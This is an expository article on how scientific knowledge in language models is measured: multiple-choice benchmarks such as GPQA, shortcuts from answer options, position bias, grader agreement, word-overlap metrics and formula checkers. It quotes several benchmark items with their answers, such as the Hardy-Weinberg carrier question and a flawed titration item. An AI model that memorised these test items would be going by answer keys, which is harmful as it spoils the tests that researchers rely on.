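# Measuring Scientific Knowledge in Language Models: Multiple-Choice, Free-Text and Rubric Scoring

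## What is being measured when a language model answers a science question?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers, scientists and safety evaluators all want to know how much science a model has learned. Developers want to compare a new model with the last one, scientists have to decide whether to rely on it, and safety evaluators worry that somebody could misuse its expertise. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule for comparing models. The result is usually a single percentage.

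A model's score on a science benchmark depends heavily on which questions are included and how the answers are marked. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports three scores for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025: 92% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science; 77% on the paper's own olympiad-style problems, which have short answers; and 25% on its open-ended research problems, which a grader marks against a list of criteria. The questions differ in difficulty as well as format, so scoring alone does not explain the gaps. Still, a reader who saw only one of these scores would get a badly skewed idea of how much science the model knows.

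### Producing an answer, knowing, understanding

This section uses one short biology question as its example, taken from *GPQA Diamond*, a results page by Vals AI, a company that tests models. In some population, one person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, a gene variant that does harm only in people with two copies. The population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, so how common each variant is determines the share of people with each combination of variants. What proportion of people carry the allele but should not expect to develop the cancer?

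If the harmful allele has frequency q, people with two copies make up q² of the population, so q² = 1/400 and q = 0.05. The other allele has frequency p = 0.95, and carriers, who have one copy of each, make up 2pq = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 of the population, or 38 people in 400.

Suppose a model replies "38/400". The reply shows that the model can produce a correct answer to this question, which is the most modest claim one could make.

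A stronger claim is that the model has the knowledge behind the answer: that affected people are q² of the population, that carriers are 2pq, and how to get from one to the other. The evidence for this is thinner, because the question is on a public web page with its solution underneath and the answer may have been in the model's training data. Changing the numbers would be an easy check. If one person in 900 were affected, the answer would be 58/900, and having memorised "38/400" would not help.

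The strongest claim about a correct answer is that it shows the model understands the science. One sign of understanding might be that the model can identify when the calculation fails. For example, the Hardy-Weinberg formula overstates the number of carriers if the population consists of two groups that rarely intermarry and the allele is common in only one of them. Philosophers disagree about what understanding requires, but on most accounts one correct numerical answer is weak evidence of it.

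People easily confuse these claims. GPQA's scoring program records whether the model picked the right letter, but Vals AI describes the questions as ones that "require deep understanding and reasoning rather than fact recall or search". That may be a fair description of what the question writers intended.

### The parts of a test

Every test of this kind has a question, an answer format, a reference answer or rubric to mark against, a grader and a summary score. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines the grading problem formally. A question Q has a set of correct answers, A_Q, and the grader has to decide whether the model's reply, R, belongs to that set. This is difficult because it is usually impossible to write down the whole set. Even for the carrier question, which is an easy case because the answer is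 a number, the set includes 38/400, 19/200, 0.095, 9.5% and "a little under one in ten".

**Multiple choice** avoids the difficulty by showing the model a list with exactly one correct answer. The wrong answers are called distractors. The carrier question has these options: (A) 1/400, (B) 19/400, (C) 20/400, (D) 38/400. The distractors are rather well made. 1/400 is the share of people with the disease, 20/400 is q itself, and 19/400 is pq, which is what you get if you forget the factor of two. The grader is a few lines of code. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, describes the routine. The prompt includes an instruction to finish with a line such as "Answer: D", and the program searches for that pattern, then tries several looser ones if it finds nothing. It takes the last match in case the model corrected itself along the way.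 Blind guessing earns 25%. A model can also compare the options with one another, and researchers measure how well it can do from the options alone as choice-only accuracy, the share of questions it gets right with the question hidden.

In a **free-text** format, the model is given only the question and answers in its own words. A string-matching program compares the characters of the reply with those of the benchmark's reference answer, here "38/400", so it rejects "9.5%" unless somebody has written a rule for converting fractions. Such rules are of little use when the answer is a phrase. One biology problem in *FrontierScience* has the reference answer "RNA polymerase elongation rate", and a sensible grader would also have to accept "how fast the polymerase moves along the gene". In answer matching, a second language model is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judges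 whether the reply means the same as the reference. This requires recognising that 9.5% equals 38/400, but no knowledge of genetics. A second model can also grade without the reference answer, but it then has to work out whether 9.5% is right.

A **rubric** is a list of criteria, each worth stated points, and it suits questions with longer answers. If the carrier question also asked when the estimate would fail, a rubric might offer two points for getting q from q², two for using 2pq, one for the final value and five for explaining which assumptions matter and why. A model that forgot the factor of two would lose a few points, whereas the same mistake on the multiple-choice version leads to option B and no credit. Wang and colleagues use ten-point rubrics, count a score of seven or more as a success, and have a language model, GPT-5, do the marking.

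The summary score is typically the share of questions marked correct, sometimes averaged over several runs. It doesn't distinguish between the different reasons a model can lose marks. If the model writes "19/400", it has made a model error. If it writes "9.5%" and the program rejects it, the mark is lost to a grader error. A mark can also be lost to a benchmark error, where the question or the reference answer is faulty.

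One of the worked examples used in one version of the prompt on the same Vals AI page seems to contain an error. In the problem, 0.056 g of iron (one millimole) is dissolved in acid and titrated with 0.02 M permanganate. Each permanganate ion reacts with five iron ions, so even if all the iron dissolves, the first equivalence point comes at 10 mL. The printed solution puts it at 25 mL. None of the options gives the volumes implied by the stated quantities, so a model that did the chemistry properly would have no correct answer to choose.

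### Reliability, construct validity and agreement between graders

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures.

Multiple choice is very reliable. Code that looks for a letter gives the same reply the same mark every time, and different testers get similar totals. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 94.6% for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Vals AI has 95.2%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figures are 93.7% and 93.4%. Chandak and colleagues argue that multiple choice reliably measures multiple-choice performance but has poor construct validity as a measure of generating answers, which is what people use language models for.

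With free-text answers, reliability is no longer something one can take for granted, because the grader has to exercise judgement. Two graders may disagree, and it helps to have a number for how much. The obvious one is the share of replies on which they agree. But two graders who accept most replies will agree often by luck alone. Scott's π corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

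Say two graders mark the same 100 answers, with these results:

| | Grader 2 accepts | Grader 2 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader 1 accepts** | 50 | 5 |
| **Grader 1 rejects** | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 50 + 30 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. For chance agreement, Scott's method pools the two graders. Grader 1 accepted 55 answers and grader 2 accepted 65, which makes 120 acceptances in 200 decisions, a rate of 0.60. Two graders who accepted at that rate at random would both accept 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the time and both reject 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and

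π = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58.

So the graders' agreement was a bit more than halfway between chance and perfect. A π of 1 means they always agree, 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the answers are right, as is increasingly the case with strong models. Suppose two graders both accept the same 90 answers out of 100, and each accepts five of the remaining ten that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is 0.90. The pooled acceptance rate is 0.95, so chance agreement is 0.905 and π is about −0.05. The graders never reject the same answer, so they have shown no shared ability to spot a wrong one.

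Chandak and colleagues calculate π between two people to see how consistent human marking is, and between a person and each automatic grader to see which automatic method comes closest to human judgement. The second comparison is evidence of validity only to the extent that the human marks are trustworthy, because two graders working from the same faulty reference answer can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

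### Why multiple choice became the default

Frederick J. Kelly, an American educator, introduced the multiple-choice format in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to essay marking, which did not scale to mass schooling. He later regretted some of the consequences and warned that standardised tests of this type reduced learning to the search for shortcuts.

Like the schools before them, researchers who test language models have too many answers and too few qualified people to mark them. They could also reuse a century's worth of exam questions. MMLU, a 2020 benchmark that became a standard measure of general knowledge, contains four-option questions from human exams, including the American tests for graduate-school entry and medical licensing. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) attribute the popularity of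 multiple choice to its simplicity and its similarity to the way people are tested. They argue that it still needs reform because it is weak at testing whether a model can generate an answer, fits poorly with how people use models, and does not fully test knowledge.

As models improved, new benchmarks mostly kept the multiple-choice format but made the test harder. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from four to ten, with a language model writing the extra distractors. GPQA, released in November 2023, used harder questions.

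### GPQA from 2023 to 2026

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes it as 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. GPQA's developers checked that the questions were "Google-proof" by giving them to skilled people from outside the relevant field. These people had full web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after excluding cases that the experts themselves later identified as faulty.

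Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not. That selection makes it hard to compare models with humans. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page applies the 65% figure to Diamond, but this cannot be the original experts' score there, because a question was included only if they had answered it correctly. Wang and colleagues put the expert baseline at 70%, which is probably a fair approximate figure.

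GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. OpenAI's later models scored higher in results collected by Vals AI, with 50% for GPT-4o (May 2024 version), 73% for o1, 84% for o3 and 92% for GPT-5.2. (o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained to write out extended working before they answer.) Scores therefore rose from well below expert level to well above it in two years. The top score on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is now 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026.

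At scores this high, the test no longer separates the leading models. The top ten on the Vals AI list, as of 1 September 2026, lie between 93.2% and 95.5%, a spread of four or five questions, which chance alone can produce. If we treat the 198 questions as a sample of all those that experts might have written to the same standard, a score of 96% has a standard error of √(0.96 × 0.04 / 198), or about 1.4 percentage points. Some of the few questions that models still miss may also contain errors, in which case part of the remaining gap to 100% comes from the benchmark rather than the models.

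Models with similar GPQA scores can perform very differently on other tests. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both score 93.7% on GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench Science, which has models carry out research workflows on a computer, Opus 5 scores 30.0% and Fable 5.1 scores 52.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, lower than both, despite a slightly higher GPQA score.

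Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September. The research organisation Epoch AI had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). It treated GPQA as typical of benchmarks built from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within hours and do better than the models. Epoch AI thinks new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of those properties. Giving up easy grading means accepting answers that a program cannot mark just by checking which letter the model chose.

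## How much of a multiple-choice score comes from the options?

Someone who has forgotten that the carrier frequency is 2pq can still get the carrier question right by testing the four options against the disease rate in the question, 1/400. Option D is 38/400. If 38 people in 400 have one copy of the harmful allele and one person has two, there are 40 harmful copies among the group's 800 copies of the gene. That makes q equal to 1/20 and q² equal to 1/400, which matches the disease rate. Options A, B and C fail the same check. This method wouldn't work without the list of options.

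Chandak and colleagues stress that multiple choice sets a different task from free text, because the model only has to tell the correct answer from the other options, not produce it. A model that can produce the correct answer can usually also pick it from a list, but the reverse doesn't follow.

A model can earn a mark without the knowledge the question was meant to test. It can work backwards from an option, guess blindly, or eliminate the options it can identify as wrong and guess among the rest. If the distractors resemble each other more than they resemble the right answer, it can pick the odd one out. A model may also favour one letter, which is called position bias and earns a mark whenever the right answer has that letter.

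### Answering with the question hidden

Hiding the question is the most direct way to find out how much information the options contain. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option from the list alone. Where a benchmark had no separate training set, they trained on half of it and tested on the other half. The last column below rescales each result so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect score.

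| Benchmark | Chance | Choice-only accuracy | Share of the way from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

SuperGPQA is a much broader graduate-level test that experts wrote with help from language models. MMLU-Pro's developers meant it to be harder than MMLU, yet the classifier did better on it, probably because a language model wrote the extra wrong options and a classifier can learn the style of machine-written wrong answers. On an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a model, accuracy from the options alone rose to 61%.

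These figures show that the right and wrong options are statistically separable, but not that models on a leaderboard use the difference. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples. Without that training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it with the options alone. A model that is also given the question may answer it without relying on differences between the options. However, 41% is a lower bound on the accuracy possible from the options alone, since a better classifier might score higher.

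Some recent models can often answer from the options alone without special training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 18 models on four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, after removing every question that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, could usually answer without seeing the question text. With that text hidden, GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close behind, two other models had smaller but clear gains, and the other fourteen gained almost nothing from the options. Ovcharov checked whether the models had memorised the exam, which is public, and found no evidence that this explained the result.

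This result comes from law, but the explanation should also apply to science. The options were complete statements, and a false statement about law or enzymes can look false even without the question. On a Swiss law exam where the options only pointed to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"), GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% from the options alone, which is no better than guessing. Options that are bare numbers, as in the carrier question, probably reveal less than complete statements but more than these pointers.

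### Is success without the question always a fault?

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined how models answer when they see only the options. It tested 12 models on items from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a school science test, with and without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Letting models reason before answering usually helped when they had the question, but it improved options-only accuracy in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

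The researchers then read 180 of the reasoning traces and found that some of the tricks were shallow. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could see only the options, chose the car engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

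In the traces, the models more often recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly. A model that works out the question and then answers it has used some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The traces passed three standard checks but may still not faithfully describe what the model did. Some of the questions may also have been in the training data.

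Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built this distinction into an auditing tool. The tool counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it without seeing it and also fail to guess what it was. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the apparent rate of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Raw choice-only accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how faulty a benchmark is.

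Even so, the score does not show that a model can produce answers. A scientist who asks a model a question does not supply a list with the answer on it, so the ability to reconstruct a question from such a list does not help them.

### How much models gain when they see both

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much the options add in an ordinary test, where the model also sees the question, which hidden-question experiments can't show. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. In one format, the model saw the question and options together and then reasoned. In another, it saw only the question and gave a free-text answer. In a third, it reasoned about the question first, then saw the options and had to name a letter immediately.

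To compare the first two formats, they needed to allow for lucky guesses. Let A_MC be accuracy with options, A_FT free-text accuracy and k the number of options. Their measure of exploitation is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

Suppose k = 4, A_MC = 0.85 and A_FT = 0.60. Then

E = (0.85 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

Out of 100 questions, the model can answer 60 without the options. If it guesses blindly on the other 40, it should get 10 more right, for a total of 70. It actually gets 85, so the options add 15 marks beyond what blind guessing would give.

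Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was larger still for reasoning models. Luck explains part of such a gap, but nearly every model still did better with options after the researchers allowed for it. Models that worked out an answer, made a small slip and picked the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

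Not all of E is exploitation in the ordinary sense. The formula assumes that a model knows an answer completely or not at all, so partial knowledge raises E. Options also clarify vague questions by showing what units or level of detail the author wanted. A program marked the free-text answers, so any correct answer it rejected would have lowered A_FT and raised E. Raman and colleagues removed questions that obviously depended on their options or had answers the program could not read, but such filtering is never perfect.

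The highest possible E also falls as models improve. OpenAI's o3 scored 77% without options, so with four options per question, even a perfect multiple-choice score would give it an E of only 0.17. A low E for a strong model may just mean that it had little room to improve.

The best support for multiple choice comes from the third format, in which models reasoned first and saw the options only at the end. Their scores remained a good proxy for free-text performance. Multiple-choice scores become a worse proxy mainly when models reason *about* the options. Most reasoning models are hard to test in the third format because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. Users can switch reasoning off in the Qwen3 models, so the researchers could test them properly. The Qwen3 models gained more from seeing the options early than any of the non-reasoning models did.

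Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "none of the above". The replaced option was the correct answer in a quarter of the four-option questions and a distractor in the rest. Most models' scores fell, by up to 15 points. When "none of the above" was correct, DeepSeek R1 (70B) chose it on 58% of questions and chose a wrong option on the other 42%. It rarely chose "none of the above" when another option was correct.

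Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, isolate the effect of elimination more cleanly. They pool the options from several questions on the same topic into one list and ask the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should score as well as before, provided that no other option in the pool is also correct, but one that relied on ruling out three weak distractors now has to rule out many more, some of which are correct answers to the other questions. The pool contains 20 options for five questions in GPQA and 30 options for three questions in MMLU-Pro.

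| Model | GPQA, normal | GPQA, pooled | MMLU-Pro, normal | MMLU-Pro, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4% | 35.4% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6% | 23.4% | 42.6% | 25.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, the strongest model lost about one point and Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly 18. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that multiple choice raises weak models' scores the most. The GPQA results fit that conclusion less well. There, the mid-ranked gpt-oss-120b lost more than the weak models did, perhaps because models already close to 25% have few points to lose. The longer prompt does not explain the drops, because when the researchers filled the pool with irrelevant options instead on a reading-comprehension test, every text model did at least as well as on the normal version.

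Pooling leaves the right answer on the page, while free text removes it. A loss of one point from pooling is therefore compatible with a gap of 30 or more from free text if strong models rarely need elimination but still benefit a lot from having the answer to recognise or check, as with 38/400. Eltahir and colleagues also turned reasoning off or down to its minimum, which leaves little room for working backwards. It is still unclear how much of a frontier model's GPQA score comes from that kind of checking.

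### Position bias

The standard test for position bias is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) applies this test to 41 versions of openly available models on 12 benchmarks. A common bias score is the standard deviation of how often the model picks each letter. The paper proves that, with balanced rotations, this score is the product of the flip rate (the share of questions where the chosen answer changes with the order) and the skew (how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters).

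A model that flips often but only slightly favours one letter can have the same bias score as a model that flips rarely but always picks that letter when it does. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions, and on those it picks A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. Its skew is √[(0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4] ≈ 0.087, so its bias score is 0.20 × 0.087 ≈ 0.017. A second model flips on only 4% of questions but always answers A on them. Its skew is about 0.433, so its bias score is also 0.04 × 0.433 ≈ 0.017.

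More accurate models change their answers much less often when the options are reordered. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* reports a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the rate of these flips, which are most common where the model's top two options are nearly tied. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the same pattern on the American law-school entrance test, where shuffling the options changed 0.5–6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25–30% of small models', and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Position bias should therefore barely affect a strong model's total score on a shuffled test.

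The position of the correct answer matters more when the model has little else to go on. With the question hidden, Ovcharov found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 12% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65% when it was at D. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29%, which is better than chance, but only because it answered A on 92% of items and the correct answer was at A unusually often. To check for this, Ovcharov put the correct answer under each of the four letters in turn. If a model ignores what the options say, its four accuracies must add up to 1. GPT-5.6's added up to 2.01, so it was using the content of the options.

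Testers can divide out a model's estimated preference for each letter, which reduces the skew but hardly changes the flip rate. They can also combine the model's answers to the options in original and reversed order, which removes about a third of the flips. Ok and colleagues found that this works partly by making the model give the same wrong answer each time. *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from scientific papers, used a majority vote over three orderings after its system chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Accuracy on a development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but that was only two more correct answers.

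GPQA Diamond's source file always lists the correct answer first, so a model that always answered A would get full marks if the options weren't shuffled. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people who saw the unshuffled version picked the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other tests, and treats this as position bias. But the first option was always right, so 38.2% is also their accuracy, and the comparison can't separate bias from knowledge.

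### Harder distractors and other formats

A common fix is to add more and better distractors. Going from four options to ten lowers the expected score for blind guessing from 25% to 10%. Raman and colleagues found that, when the question was hidden, most models could exploit MMLU-Pro's options less than MMLU's. They still beat chance, however, and reasoning models exploited MMLU-Pro's options more than other models exploited MMLU's.

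Adding distractors can also introduce faulty ones. Balepur and colleagues' *BenchMarker* audit, which used language models to find faults, flagged implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7% for MMLU. It flagged distractors that were actually correct in 22%, compared with 10% for MMLU. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. These percentages are rough because the automatic judges agree only moderately with human ones, but some of MMLU-Pro's extra difficulty is clearly spurious.

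Discarding questions that a model can answer blind doesn't help much either, since GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% blind on Ovcharov's filtered set. When Ovcharov instead replaced the distractors with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet 4.6's blind accuracy fell from 39% to 17%. That is well below chance, so the options still contain a usable clue, and a model could learn to avoid whichever one looks most plausible.

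Multiple-response questions, where more than one option can be correct, are harder to answer by elimination because finding the single best option is not enough. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) uses questions with at least two correct options, and its strictest score requires the exact set. With five options there are 26 possible sets, so a blind guess succeeds about 4% of the time. But models tend to select too few options, so a mostly correct answer may earn no credit.

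In a related format, the model must judge every statement true or false. *ScienceArena* (2026) tests models on recent science olympiads. It describes many of the biology questions as rewarding careful elimination, and the best model scored 431 out of 453. On one item that required a consistent set of verdicts about data, six frontier models averaged only 2.83 out of 5. That item was chosen to illustrate a weakness, so it isn't evidence of how common such failures are.

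Option-by-option verification goes furthest in limiting what a model can gain from the options, because the model sees them one at a time and cannot compare them. To pass a question, it must accept the correct option and reject all the others. Chandak and colleagues found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% this way and 52% with free-text answers, although the two methods often differed on which questions it got right. Verification can be too strict. A model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 81% of four-option questions but only 60% of ten-option ones.

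### The case for keeping multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues' 2025 position paper argues for reforming multiple choice rather than abandoning it. They think it suits tests of comprehension and of whether a model can recognise a correct factual answer. Recognising correct answers is useful because a model that ranks search results or grades other models' work has to compare answers it did not write.

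One proposal is to borrow scoring rules from educational testing. With negative marking, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose 1/3 and a blank earn nothing. A blind guess among four options is then worth 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0 on average. But a model that can rule out two options still expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.33, so the rule only removes the reward for blind guessing. Under probability scoring, the model states its confidence in each option, which lets the tester distinguish a guess from knowledge. Under elimination scoring, the model crosses out wrong options and stops when it is unsure, so the score reflects partial knowledge.

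The wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its actual mistake, according to the summary accompanying the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. This seems to weaken a traditional argument for multiple-choice questions, that a good distractor reveals the mistake behind it, as 19/400 does for someone who forgot the factor of two.

Asking for an explanation as well as a letter would help with that. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a model asked what heat, light and sound are forms of. It picks "fuel", then explains that all three are forms of energy. A marker who saw only the letter would probably conclude that the model didn't know the answer, but the explanation shows that it did. However, somebody has to mark the explanation, and avoiding that work was the main reason for using multiple choice.

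## Why do string matching and word overlap misjudge scientific answers?

The simplest way to mark a free-text answer is to have a program compare its words with a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a mutation's effect on a protein is "the mutation increases binding affinity". One model replies "the mutation decreases binding affinity", which is false but shares four of the reference answer's five words. Another replies "it binds more tightly", which is true but shares none of them.

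### Comparing words

**Exact match** gives credit only if the two texts are the same. Most versions first lowercase both and delete punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Both replies score 0, which is correct for the false one but not for the true one.

**Token-level F1** gives partial credit for shared words. (A token is a unit of text, here a word.) Precision is the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply, and

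F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Without the article, the reference has four words. The false reply shares three of them, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and F1 is 0.75. The true reply shares none and scores 0. F1 weights every word equally, so a wrong word that reverses the meaning lowers the score no more than any other wrong word. F1 also ignores word order, so "affinity binding increases mutation" would score 1.

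**BLEU** comes from machine translation and **ROUGE** from summarisation. BLEU-4 calculates precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and penalises replies that are shorter than the reference. Among the ROUGE scores, ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, much as F1 does, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If we keep the article, the false reply scores 0.80 on both ROUGE scores. It scores 0 on the basic version of BLEU-4 because the changed word is in the middle and breaks every run of three. But the harmless change from "increases" to "raises" also gives 0.

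**Embedding similarity** compares words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to reflect how people use each word in context. BERTScore, a common version, pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. "It binds more tightly" could therefore get some credit. However, words with opposite meanings occur in similar contexts, so "increases" and "decreases" tend to have similar embeddings, and the false reply would probably still score well.

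These scores can also give a misleading comparison of models. *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025) tested 14 models on 4,969 open-ended questions from French medical exams and scored the answers in four ways, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the scores from a language model that compared each answer with the expert's.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
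| o3 | 16.3 | 1.9 | 76.9 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 76.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.9 | 1.3 | 73.9 | 47.3 |
| BioMistral-7B, fine-tuned | 5.6 | 0.5 | 73.6 | 24.2 |

ROUGE and BLEU put DeepSeek-R1 slightly ahead of o3, while the model grader puts o3 about eight points ahead. BERTScore barely separates o3 from a small model whose answers the grader mostly marked wrong. The grader can also be wrong, and Bazoge computed BERTScore with a model trained on English, which may have made it less sensitive to French. Still, it is hard to believe that the first and last models in this table are nearly equal.

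Earlier research on general question answering had described these problems. Bulian and colleagues (2022) argued that F1 implies a gradual scale where there often isn't one, and that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. Kamalloo and colleagues (2023) marked models' answers by hand and found that in more than half of the cases where word matching failed, the model's answer meant the same as the reference.

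### Formulas, units and conventions

Many scientific answers are numbers or formulas, and a program can check these in better ways than comparing characters. A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from the reply, parses it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. For formulas, the checker typically uses SymPy, a free algebra program that can subtract one formula from the other and see whether the result simplifies to zero, or put the same numbers into both and compare the results.

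Even extracting the answer can fail. Bazoge found that some smaller reasoning models made up a list of options while working on an open-ended question, then returned only a letter from it.

Units often cause problems when a checker compares an answer with the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about an angle where the reference was π/4 and the checker rejected the model's answer of 45°. A developer could add a rule for converting degrees, but checkers would need a great many such rules, and some depend on what the question asked.

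Sign conventions cause similar trouble. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-mark benchmark answers that had been counted as wrong. One question was to find the force between the ends of a polymer when they are a small distance x apart. The reference answer was the size of the attraction, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same size with a minus sign to show that the force pulls the ends together. The grader rejected this, perhaps because of the sign or perhaps because the model had included an extra factor that tends to 1 for small x. The grader was a language model, so conventions can cause problems for model graders as well as rigid programs.

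When a question leaves the normalisation unspecified, there may be no single right answer to check against. Another question in the audit asks for the lowest energy of a system of interacting spins with the coupling strength set to 1, without specifying whether that number multiplies Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each energy term contains two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The fault is in the question, and the only fix is to state the convention there, as the expert reviewer did.

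For numbers, the checker also needs a tolerance. In the carrier question from earlier, the exact answer is 0.095, but for a rare allele geneticists often approximate 2pq as 2q, which gives 0.10. A checker with a 1% tolerance rejects 0.10, and one with a 10% tolerance accepts it. Which tolerance is right depends on whether the answer has to be exact.

A fixed relative tolerance can also accept wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. Answering 10,001 instead of 10,000 is fine for a distance in metres but wrong for the number of ways to arrange something.

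### Partial credit for a nearly correct formula

Checkers usually mark a formula right or wrong, so an answer with one wrong coefficient scores the same as a nonsensical one. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 physics problems whose answers are single formulas, introduced the Expression Edit Distance (EED) score to give partial credit.

The program extracts the final formula from the reply, converts it and the reference into SymPy's format, and simplifies both, treating all symbols as positive. If they are equivalent, the score is 100. Otherwise, it represents each formula as a tree whose nodes are numbers, symbols, functions and operations. It then finds the cheapest way to turn one tree into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing nodes. Dividing that cost by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives the relative distance r, and

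- score = 100 if r = 0
- score = 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- score = 0 if r is larger.

Suppose the reference answer is 4mv²/l. SymPy represents this as a product of 4, m, v² and l⁻¹. The expression has nine nodes: one for the product, one each for 4 and m, and three for each power (the operation, the base and the exponent). If a model answers 3mv²/l, replacing one node corrects it, so r = 1/9 and the score is about 49.

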